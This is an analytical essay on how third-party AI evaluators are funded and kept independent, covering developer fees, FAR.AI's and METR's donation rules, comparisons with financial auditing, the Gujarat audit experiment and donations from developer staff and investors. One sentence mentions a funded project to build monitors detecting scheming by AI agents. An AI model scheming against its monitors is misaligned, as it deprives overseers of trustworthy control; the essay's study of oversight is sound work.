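Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* openly acknowledges a conflict of interest, since some funders make products the institute tests. The institute claims sole responsibility for its standards, research and evaluations, and full editorial control over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders can't sit on its advisory board. These rules keep funders out of particular decisions, but a funder could still end its support after a bad rating. Common Sense Media has not announced a cap like FAR.AI's.

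Common Sense Media's ratings so far show no sign of favoritism, but they are weak evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists the group's ratings of ChatGPT-5 as "high risk" and Claude as "moderate risk". ChatGPT-5 got the same rating as a Google product for schools, although OpenAI's foundation supports the group and Google isn't on the list of funders. Grok, whose developer isn't on the list either, got the worse rating of "unacceptable risk". The products may simply differ in safety, and Common Sense Media was already assessing chatbots before it founded the institute. Ratings from several years of developer funding would be stronger evidence.

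The institute is in an easier position than an evaluator such as Apollo. It mostly needs products that are already on sale, so a developer can't easily prevent a test by refusing early access. It also plans to release its tests as open-source software, which other groups could run to check its scores. Developers' influence over the standards themselves would be harder to spot. Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from a standard that gave most weight to what their models already do well, even if every test against it were fair.

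The Youth AI Safety Institute models itself on independent car crash tests. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, promises that the institute will test chatbots as rigorously as testers crash cars. But the best-known independent crash tests in the United States come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and car insurers pay for them. Insurers save money when cars are safer, so they have little reason to want a flattering result. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets part of its money from AI developers, who are the equivalent of carmakers in this comparison.

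### The case for accepting developer money

Supporters of paid evaluation can argue that it is fair for a developer to pay for testing as part of the cost of releasing a model, since the developer creates the risk and expects to profit. FAR.AI uses a version of this argument when it refuses to subsidize private actors. If donors pay instead, the developer has no financial reason to consider whether a safer design would need less testing.

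I find this argument convincing on why developers should pay, but it doesn't show that they should also pick the evaluator and negotiate the contract. A government could charge developers a fee for the same amount and choose the evaluators itself.

The second argument is that fee income grows with demand. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the assessments that the growing number of advanced models will need. An evaluator that covers its costs on each job can hire more people as it gets more jobs. Apollo became a company mainly for this reason. Epoch AI is funded mostly by grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google.

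A strict cap removes most of this advantage. If developers wanted to buy $10 million of testing a year from FAR.AI, it would need $90 million a year from other sources before it could accept. FAR.AI's policy makes sense for a research group that does some consulting, but would be close to useless for an organization that aimed to test every major model. Anyone who accepts the argument from scale has to rely on safeguards other than a low cap.

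The third argument is precedent. Manufacturers pay for product certification, and companies pay the accountants who audit their books, yet investors still rely on audited accounts. If being paid by the client made audits worthless, the practice should have collapsed long ago. Apollo wants to copy well-established industries because of this kind of experience. Financial auditing is probably the most useful example because its rules on independence are so detailed.

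### How far the comparison with financial auditors holds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) has contributors from Apollo, METR, GovAI, Transluce and Epoch AI, which have very different funding rules. The paper presents financial auditing as an encouraging example of outsiders reviewing highly sensitive information and publishing conclusions that other people use. It also describes large gaps between financial audits and current AI tests, in which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of results.

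Some of Apollo's rules already resemble those for auditors. US regulations forbid auditors to accept fees that depend on their findings, and Apollo refuses such fees by choice. The regulations also limit owning shares in clients, more strictly than Apollo does. A whole firm can lose its independent status if a member of the audit team owns shares in the client, and the restriction extends to close family and to partners in the same office.

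Other protections are missing because an evaluator can't create them alone. The table compares the audit of a US public company with a paid evaluation of a frontier model in late 2026.

| Question | Financial audit | Paid AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company do without it? | No, the law requires an audit every year | Generally yes; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Who hires and pays? | A committee of independent directors | Whoever the developer chooses |
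| What if the company withholds information? | The auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one | The contract decides what the evaluator may publish |
| Must the outsider report wrongdoing? | Yes, in serious cases to the regulator | No general duty, and confidentiality terms may forbid it |
| Who can sue over a false report? | Investors, in certain cases | The public has no comparable special right |
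| Who inspects the outsider's work? | A national oversight board | No equivalent body |
| Can it sell the client other services? | The law bans many of them | Each evaluator sets its own rule |

FAR.AI's policy on reporting is weaker than the legal duty of auditors in the US. FAR.AI may contact "appropriate oversight bodies when warranted", but it warns that a non-disclosure agreement can limit what it reports. An auditor's client can't use a contract to cancel the auditor's duty. Under US securities law, an auditor that discovers a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the commission.

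Liability weakens the financial incentive to go easy on a client. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who buy newly issued shares sue an auditor if the accounts it certified contained a material falsehood. The auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier gives up an expected $3 million in future contracts when it writes one harsh report. If it writes a mild report instead, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering what it left out, the penalty would have to be $30 million for the expected penalty to match the $3 million, since 0.10 × 30 = 3. An AI evaluator that was caught would lose some of its reputation and might face a claim for fraud or breach of contract, but for a small organization these probably would not add up to $30 million.

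Liability on that scale could also bankrupt honest evaluators or drive them out of the field. There is no settled method for testing AI models, and even a careful team can miss a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection, designed not to excuse negligence, for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices. It seems right to agree on those practices first, because a court can't fairly punish an evaluator for ignoring practices that nobody has agreed on.

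AI auditors also lack oversight. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

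A cap on the share of revenue from one source can miss dependence within part of an organization. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have met FAR.AI's 10 percent limit. But its Houston office and the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more heavily than the firm as a whole did. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard to show what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron is a poor example of this.

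Roughly half of the $52 million was for services other than the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit, including the design of financial information systems. Apollo's sale of monitoring software raises a similar problem. If a developer installed Watcher and Apollo then evaluated the developer's safeguards, Apollo could be judging its own product.

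The precedent of financial auditing supports only the claim that client payment can work when the law makes the audit compulsory, gives the auditor duties the client can't waive, and punishes serious failures. Apollo and FAR.AI can copy some of the professional rules, but they can't give themselves a right to inspect a developer or a legal duty to report it. Financial auditing has all these legal protections and, as Brundage and colleagues note, still struggles with conflicts of interest. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

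## The case for paying evaluators through a third party

A developer that hires an evaluator chooses who does the work, negotiates the fee and pays it. Supporters of third-party payment want developers to keep covering the cost, but want someone else to choose the evaluator and negotiate the fee. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear losing its next contract over a harsh report. Anthropic says it would like such an arrangement in the long term.

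### Ways to separate payment from choice

The simplest design is a pooled fund. Several developers pay into it, and independent grantmakers invite proposals, choose the recipients and pay them. No recipient depends on a single company for its grant, and a company that dislikes a report can't cancel the grant that funded it.

The closest existing example is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the money came from the industry body's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking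 experience.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The developers' own association therefore now runs a fund that was meant to be somewhat independent of them. The Forum could presumably have looked for another outside administrator instead.

The fund's second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $450,000 each. The recipients, chosen from over 100 applicants, included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio's was to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. These are research grants, so the fund hasn't yet shown whether pooled money could pay for an assessment of a contributor's next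 model.

It is also unclear whether a grant from this fund counts as developer money. Apollo refuses grants from companies it evaluates, but developers supplied part of this grant. Apollo may have won it before publishing that rule. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap might apply too, because it covers charities acting on a developer's behalf, and that description fits the fund better now than when Meridian ran it.

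Government contracts are a second design. A public agency decides what it wants to know, invites bids, chooses an evaluator and pays it from its own budget. The EU's AI Office already buys work from METR and Transluce this way. Developers don't choose the evaluator, but taxpayers bear the cost instead of developers. The UK's Alignment Project partly fixes this, because OpenAI contributes money and a government institute selects the projects.

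A levy would make developers pay by law. Suppose a government wants $100 million a year for evaluations, and three developers have annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. Each company would owe the same amount however harsh its evaluation was. Developers also couldn't save money by opting out, as they could with a voluntary pool. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar problem with voluntary audits, which could put responsible developers at a disadvantage because only they would bear the costs.

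US public companies already pay a compulsory fee, based largely on their market value, to help fund the board that inspects audit firms. But they still choose and pay their own auditors, so the fee funds only the oversight of audit firms.

The last design gives the choice of auditor to a regulator. It can stand alone, with the developer paying a fee that the regulator sets, or it can be combined with a levy. A combined version might work like this:

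1. The regulator collects the levy.
2. It accredits evaluators and records which risks each of them is qualified to test.
3. For each developer, it draws an evaluator at random from those who are qualified and have no conflict of interest.
4. It pays a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings.
5. It sends a second team to repeat some of the tests.

A harsh report would not reduce the evaluator's chance of being drawn again, which removes most of the pressure described in the repeat-contract argument. The developer could still exert influence in other ways, such as offering jobs to the evaluator's staff or buying the evaluator's software.

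### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how auditors respond to such a scheme comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested most of these steps over two years with the state's environmental regulator.

Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to commission yearly audits since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. But auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

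The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, which was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
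- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. The median visit came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The accuracy bonus differs from the outcome-dependent pay that Apollo refuses, since an auditor earned no more for finding a clean plant than a dirty one. The fixed fee also corrected a price that was too low. Under the old rules, plants reported paying about $480 on average, less than the researchers' estimated cost of the required measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

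Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the repeated readings were over it. Auditors had put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19 percent of the repeated readings fell there.

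Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but around 5 points of false reporting remained.

More honest firms might have been keener to join the new scheme, which would have exaggerated its effect. The researchers could check this because some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work changed what auditors reported.

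Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The researchers had too few plants to test each new rule separately, so they tested the rules as a package. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from payment through the pool. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

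Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the package to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee. Without repeat readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The AI Safety Fund resembles only the pool, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of what such a fund would achieve alone.

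Another limit of the experiment is that the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants contributed nothing. The study therefore shows what can happen when a company neither chooses nor pays its auditor, but it doesn't test a scheme in which the companies finance the pool and might try to influence it.

### What does not carry over to AI

A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Repeating an AI evaluation is harder. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum writes that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test, including the exact prompts. Small differences in wording or settings can also change the results. If two teams disagreed about a model's hacking ability, a regulator would often struggle to decide which deserved the accuracy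 bonus.

Regulators had also set a legal limit for each pollutant, so it was clear what counted as a false report of compliance. AI evaluators often have to decide for themselves what to count. METR, for example, reached three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without making up any numbers. Random assignment might make such judgments more impartial, but a back-check could not easily show that an evaluator had judged wrongly.

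The old system in Gujarat was unusually bad. Auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers beforehand that its reports were unreliable. There is no comparable evidence that paid AI evaluators make up results. If they are mostly honest already, third-party payment would prevent fewer false reports, and its benefit would be in subtler matters, such as which tests evaluators run and how they word their conclusions.

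The AI market is also far smaller. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so assigning auditors at random was easy. With a handful of developers and not many more capable evaluators, one evaluator might draw the same company repeatedly. But Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, even when the companies they audit hire them. They add that recent American experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight. For complex work, they suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, because learning a new client's affairs is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, where a team may need months to understand a company's systems.

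The finding most likely to apply to AI audits is that professional rules did not protect auditors from pressure to please their clients. Gujarat already required audits and certification and limited how long an auditor could serve one plant, but inaccurate reports were still widespread. Illinois and other places that require AI audits should not assume similar rules will be enough.

### What AVERI proposes and accepts

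The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has done much of the recent work on how AI audits should operate. It led the paper in which Brundage and colleagues call for new payment models. An appendix covers the risks of having the audited company pay, and the alternatives. The paper's eight recommended next steps include clearer insurance rules and audit requirements in government purchasing, but none would change who pays an auditor.

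One of the eight concerns third-party money. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat more than the central pool. A developer could still hire its own auditor but would know that someone else might check the auditor's work.

Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, adds that the proposed "auditor of auditors" would pay better than the government to attract AI specialists, and could fine auditors. He worries about auditors producing many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A levy could make this worse if it paid a fixed fee per audit and nobody checked the quality.

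Insurers and investors may provide another route to third-party payment. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reports Brundage's view that insurers could demand an audit before covering a developer, and investors could demand one before buying shares. An insurer that commissioned the audit itself would want to know about faults, much as car insurers do when they fund crash tests. If it only asked the developer to provide an audit, the developer could still choose the auditor.

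AVERI accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers, and Brundage says Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits. Some of AVERI's donors are current or former non-executive employees of frontier companies. At launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, and no donor had given more than half.

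AVERI is preparing pilot audits with companies but doesn't plan to become a large audit provider, so its conflicts of interest mostly concern the rules it recommends. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that writes standards auditors would check companies against, and it could gain business if audits became common. Another donor, Fathom, promotes independent verification of AI systems, and Bri Treece of Fathom advises AVERI. These donors have reasons to want more audits, but no obvious reason to want lenient ones.

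### Who pays under the new audit rules

The new American rules and proposals mostly address whether an audit happens and who may perform it. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to commission their own audits, which normally means choosing the auditor and paying its fee. Illinois will then have the same basic arrangement that Gujarat had before the experiment.

The effect of such a law depends on how it defines "independent." A definition based only on ownership and employment would count an auditor as independent even if it earned most of its income from the developer it audits. A stricter definition could limit an auditor's income from any single client or, as in Gujarat, take the choice of auditor away from the client.

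California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general could have ended a designation if a change compromised the body's independence from the AI industry. But certification would have been voluntary, and developers choosing among several bodies would have had an incentive to approach the most lenient.

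AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Enrollment alone would not change who hires the auditor, but a public register could later give a regulator the list it would need to choose auditors at random.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A developer that picks and pays an evaluator with no other ties to it could reasonably claim to have kept its pledge on independent evaluation. The pledge would also be compatible with a pooled fund, so the signatories could adopt third-party payment without waiting for a new law.

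### Objections and replies

Critics of pooled funds can point out that contributors can influence a fund without choosing individual recipients, by helping set its topics, advising on applications or declining to refill it. The AI Safety Fund is open to all three kinds of influence, since company experts had a place in its original advisory structure and the developers' association, the Forum, now runs it. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects". Outsiders can't tell which of the roughly 90 unsuccessful proposals in the second round might have embarrassed a contributor, though there is no evidence that the fund rejected any proposal for that reason.

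A better-designed pool could solve much of this. Contributors could commit money for ten years, give up any role in selection, and require the grantmakers to publish the topics they turned down. Adding philanthropic money, as the AI Safety Fund does, also makes the pool less dependent on any one company. These measures work less well against an interest that all developers share. If every contributor opposed research that supported stricter regulation, for example, the grantmakers might avoid it to keep the contributions coming. A compulsory levy deals with this better because developers can't withhold the money.

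A levy or government contract gives more power to public officials, who have their own interests. A government may want its national AI industry to grow, or may use the models in its military. Kahn reports that President Trump signed an executive order against states that pass their own AI rules. An administration with that aim could choose undemanding evaluators or cut the budget of a demanding one. The Future of Life Institute refuses all government money, which fits this concern.

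A random draw limits how far officials can favour a particular evaluator, and a levy fixed by statute gives them less control over the budget. Several governments could also commission their own evaluations of the same model. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. They still prefer a system of private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and speed.

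The third objection is that an assigned evaluator may not be able to do the job. The Forum's report on third-party assessments says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A random draw could send biology specialists to test hacking ability, or bring in a team that can't protect a model from theft. Drawing only from evaluators qualified for a particular risk would prevent the worst mismatches, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where a single organization lacks the necessary range of skills. A developer could also have the right to object to an evaluator on security grounds, as long as the regulator decides whether the objection is genuine.

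Skilled evaluators would still need the developer to give them access to its models. The Forum's report describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developer. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, even though they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Some claimed to be exempt. Kahn writes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models with systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. An American levy would need a similar duty, with penalties for refusal, or the money could go to evaluators who have no unreleased model to test.

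## Donations from developers' employees and from funders who own AI shares

An Anthropic engineer who gives $10,000 to a safety nonprofit is giving her own money. But she may have earned it by selling Anthropic shares, and a critical report from the nonprofit could lower the value of the shares she still owns. A nonprofit that refuses developer money has to decide whether such a gift counts. The same question arises with gifts from foundations and investors that own part of a developer. Nonprofits have different rules on this, and METR has changed its own.

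### METR's change of rule

Barnes described METR's earlier policy in a fundraising comment, probably in 2025, since a reply refers to a grant METR won in 2024 as last year's. METR was then open to gifts from AI lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She cited these gifts and free model access as evidence that METR was not immune from "conflicting incentives". METR thought it could manage the possible conflict of interest from employee gifts by limiting them.

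By late November 2026, METR had a much stricter rule on its website. METR says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", whatever the amount and however junior the employee. It repeats the rule on its page on Every.org, the platform it recommends for most donations. Every.org passes the gifts on in batches, so METR may have to rely on donors to read the rule and follow it.

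METR has not publicly explained why it stopped accepting donations from developers' employees. Its general argument for independent donors does not explain the change, because that argument applied equally when METR still accepted these gifts. The most likely explanation is that employees became much richer. Under the old limit, METR could have taken almost a dollar from employees for every dollar it raised elsewhere, compared with about 11 cents under FAR.AI's cap on developer money. METR also now has staff working inside Anthropic, where they might assess a donor's work.

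The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many wealthy employees give through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts in money or shares, usually gets an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends grants to other charities. The charity holding the account is the legal donor for each grant, so a rule that covered only gifts made by employees would miss this money.

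METR's wording still leaves gaps because it refers to employees but doesn't mention people who have left a company. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) lists Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, among the current and former staff who have pledged to give away part of their income. On a literal reading, METR could accept a gift from him now but couldn't have while he worked there. It could also accept one from a former executive who still owned a fortune in shares.

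Pooled funds are another possible gap. METR lists pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden among its supporters. An OpenAI employee could give to such a fund, and its managers could independently choose to support METR. This seems acceptable, since the employee wouldn't have directed the grant and so couldn't threaten to withdraw support from METR in particular.

### How much Anthropic's founders and staff may give

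Employee giving was limited for years because employees could rarely sell their shares. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the offer valued the company at $61.5 billion. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it was valued at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much.

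Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest pledge. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes the pledge as 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the initial public offering price.

Other staff have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to add to their gifts. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for these pledges and for a separate fund Anthropic has created. The table combines these estimates with the founders' pledge.

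| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share | The founders |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $53 billion | The employees, since the match supplements their gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | The fund |

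Anthropic itself gave the Public Benefit Fund 5 percent of the company's shares, so a grant from the fund would be a developer grant, much like one from the OpenAI Foundation. The fund's stake may grow by another 2 percentage points if Anthropic's valuation rises more than 50 percent above the IPO level. Its first announced commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers.

Charities have not yet received most of this money. Anthropic's IPO documents describe the founders' pledge as non-binding and revocable, according to Takvim. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares could lose value before then. Donated money may also stay in a donor-advised fund for years. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects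 AI donors to feel more urgency.

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety, though TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. At least 50 current and former Anthropic staff have taken the movement's best-known pledge, to give at least 10 percent of their income. Takvim reports that some employees have invited charity representatives to Anthropic's San Francisco offices to help them plan their giving, and that animal welfare is another popular cause. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is expanding its capacity in the hope of a boom in donations.

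AI safety nonprofits are divided on whether to accept donations from developers' employees and from funders who own AI shares. AVERI accepts money from employees who aren't executives. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international agreement to pause the development of advanced AI, is also willing to accept donations from employees. The Future of Life Institute's policy on accepting money from developers doesn't mention their employees.

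### The company's part in an employee's gift

Employees choose where to donate, but a developer can affect when they give shares and how much the recipient gets. OpenAI long gave its employees profit participation units instead of ordinary shares, and nobody could transfer these units without its approval. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* reports that employees pressed for permission to donate their units, but OpenAI repeatedly delayed a decision. A spokesperson said the company needed to control who its owners were.

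When a company lets staff donate equity directly, a charity can receive up to 40 percent more than if a US donor sold the shares first, because the donor may get a tax deduction and avoid tax on the increase in value. OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested (fully earned) equity in November 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that this was about 18 months late and that staff had only a short time to decide. The article does not suggest that OpenAI wanted to keep money from its critics, but the delay would still have affected a nonprofit that relied on these gifts.

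Anthropic's matching programme makes it harder to separate employee money from company money. The company adds three shares for each share that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share from a newer employee. If a longer-serving employee donates shares worth $10,000, Anthropic adds $30,000 and so supplies 75 percent of the money, although the employee chooses the charity. By TechCrunch's estimates, Anthropic would supply about 70 percent of the programme's total.

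A nonprofit that accepts employees' gifts but refuses company money needs a rule for company matches. AVERI's ban on cash from frontier companies would seem to exclude the $30,000 match, at least if the ban also covers shares. FAR.AI would have reason to count the match towards its 10 percent cap. If the gift and the match first go into a donor-advised fund, the nonprofit may see only a single grant and would have to ask the donor whether a developer contributed. Google also matches employees' donations, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic.

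### Funders who own part of a developer

METR's rule against donations from AI developers' employees does not cover investors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, recommends grants to METR. An early investor can therefore support METR, even though a junior Anthropic employee with a much smaller financial interest in the company can't give it $100.

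This difference is defensible because Anthropic's employees may help decide what METR sees, take part in its assessments or have their own work assessed. An outside investor usually does none of this. METR can also easily apply a rule about employment, because donors know whether they work for a frontier company. A rule about investments has to specify how large a stake matters and whether shares owned through a fund count.

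Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Much of their giving goes through their foundation, Good Ventures. KSL reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety, global health and other causes. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it.

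The transfer addresses the couple's personal gain, but the groups they fund may still depend financially on Anthropic. If the undisclosed nonprofit still owns the shares and uses them to pay for grants, its budget will rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds broadly would remove most of that connection. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the couple name the nonprofit and say what it has done with the shares.

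Coefficient's published conflict-of-interest rules address a different problem, the personal conflicts of staff who investigate grants. According to a 2025 summary, written when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, these staff must list relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each serious conflict. The staff member may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent review or withdraw from the investigation.

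The rules also forbid all staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information, and they require disclosure of any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee. The summary covers team members' private interests but doesn't discuss how the main funders' investments might affect which grants Coefficient recommends. An investigator with no AI shares could still feel pressure to avoid a grant that might harm a company the funder has invested in.

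*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that personal connections add to the problem. It reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his job there affected Coefficient's grants. Its claims should be treated with caution, because it gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for AI safety in one place and for all causes in another. The Associated Press puts the total for all causes at $8 billion.

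Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which refuses Anthropic's money. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that investors always protect their companies, since an investor could accept that rule and still discourage a campaign that threatened the company's value.

### Measuring indirect exposure

A simple calculation can show how much a nonprofit's income depends on AI shares through its donors. As an invented example, suppose a nonprofit has an annual income of $10 million and gets $3 million, or 30 percent, from one foundation. The foundation holds 40 percent of its assets in frontier developers' shares. The nonprofit's indirect exposure is

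0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percent

If the shares lose half their value and the foundation's other assets don't change, the foundation loses 20 percent of its assets (half of 40 percent). If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, its grant to the nonprofit falls from $3 million to $2.4 million. The nonprofit loses $600,000, or 6 percent of its income. A nonprofit with several such funders can repeat the calculation for each one and add the results.

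Exposure can also grow without anyone making a new investment. If the shares double instead, the foundation's assets rise by 40 percent and its grant rises to $4.2 million. AI shares then make up 80/140, or about 57 percent, of the foundation's assets, and the grant makes up 37.5 percent of the nonprofit's income, which rises to $11.2 million. The nonprofit's indirect exposure therefore increases from 12 to about 21 percent. To keep it below, say, 15 percent, the nonprofit would have to refuse part of the grant or raise more money elsewhere.

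The result depends on the assumption that grants rise and fall with funders' assets. Many foundations could use their reserves to keep grants steady after a market fall, or could sell AI shares while prices were high. A nonprofit with a signed three-year grant might see no change in its funding until the grant ended.

The 12 percent figure measures financial dependence but does not directly measure influence. A foundation could hold 40 percent of its assets in AI shares through funds it doesn't manage, and never ask what its grantees publish. A developer's chief executive might supply only 2 percent of a nonprofit's income but speak to its director every week. The nonprofit would depend less on the chief executive's money, but the chief executive would have more opportunity to influence it. Measuring dependence is therefore useful for planning a budget, but judging influence also requires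 knowing who decides on the grant and what they have asked for.

A nonprofit can hardly avoid all financial exposure to AI developers. Many foundations invest in index funds, which often own shares in large technology firms such as Google's parent company. A nonprofit that refused money from every foundation with such investments would have few left to ask. A sensible rule would focus on donors who hold a large part of their wealth in one or two developers.

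### Whether employees' gifts should count as developer money

One argument for accepting employees' gifts is that they donate as private individuals. An engineer at Google DeepMind doesn't speak for the company when she donates, and her employer may dislike the recipient. Some employees took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and Takvim reports that Anthropic's early staff hope to use their wealth to reduce the risks AI may create. A ban on employees' gifts excludes donors who understand these risks unusually well.

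Employees may also be unable to criticize their companies openly. Barnes wrote that she and many other researchers and lab employees had felt able to share honest criticism only with a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements and the informal ways a company can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues. Donating to an outside watchdog is one of the few safe ways such employees can support stricter oversight.

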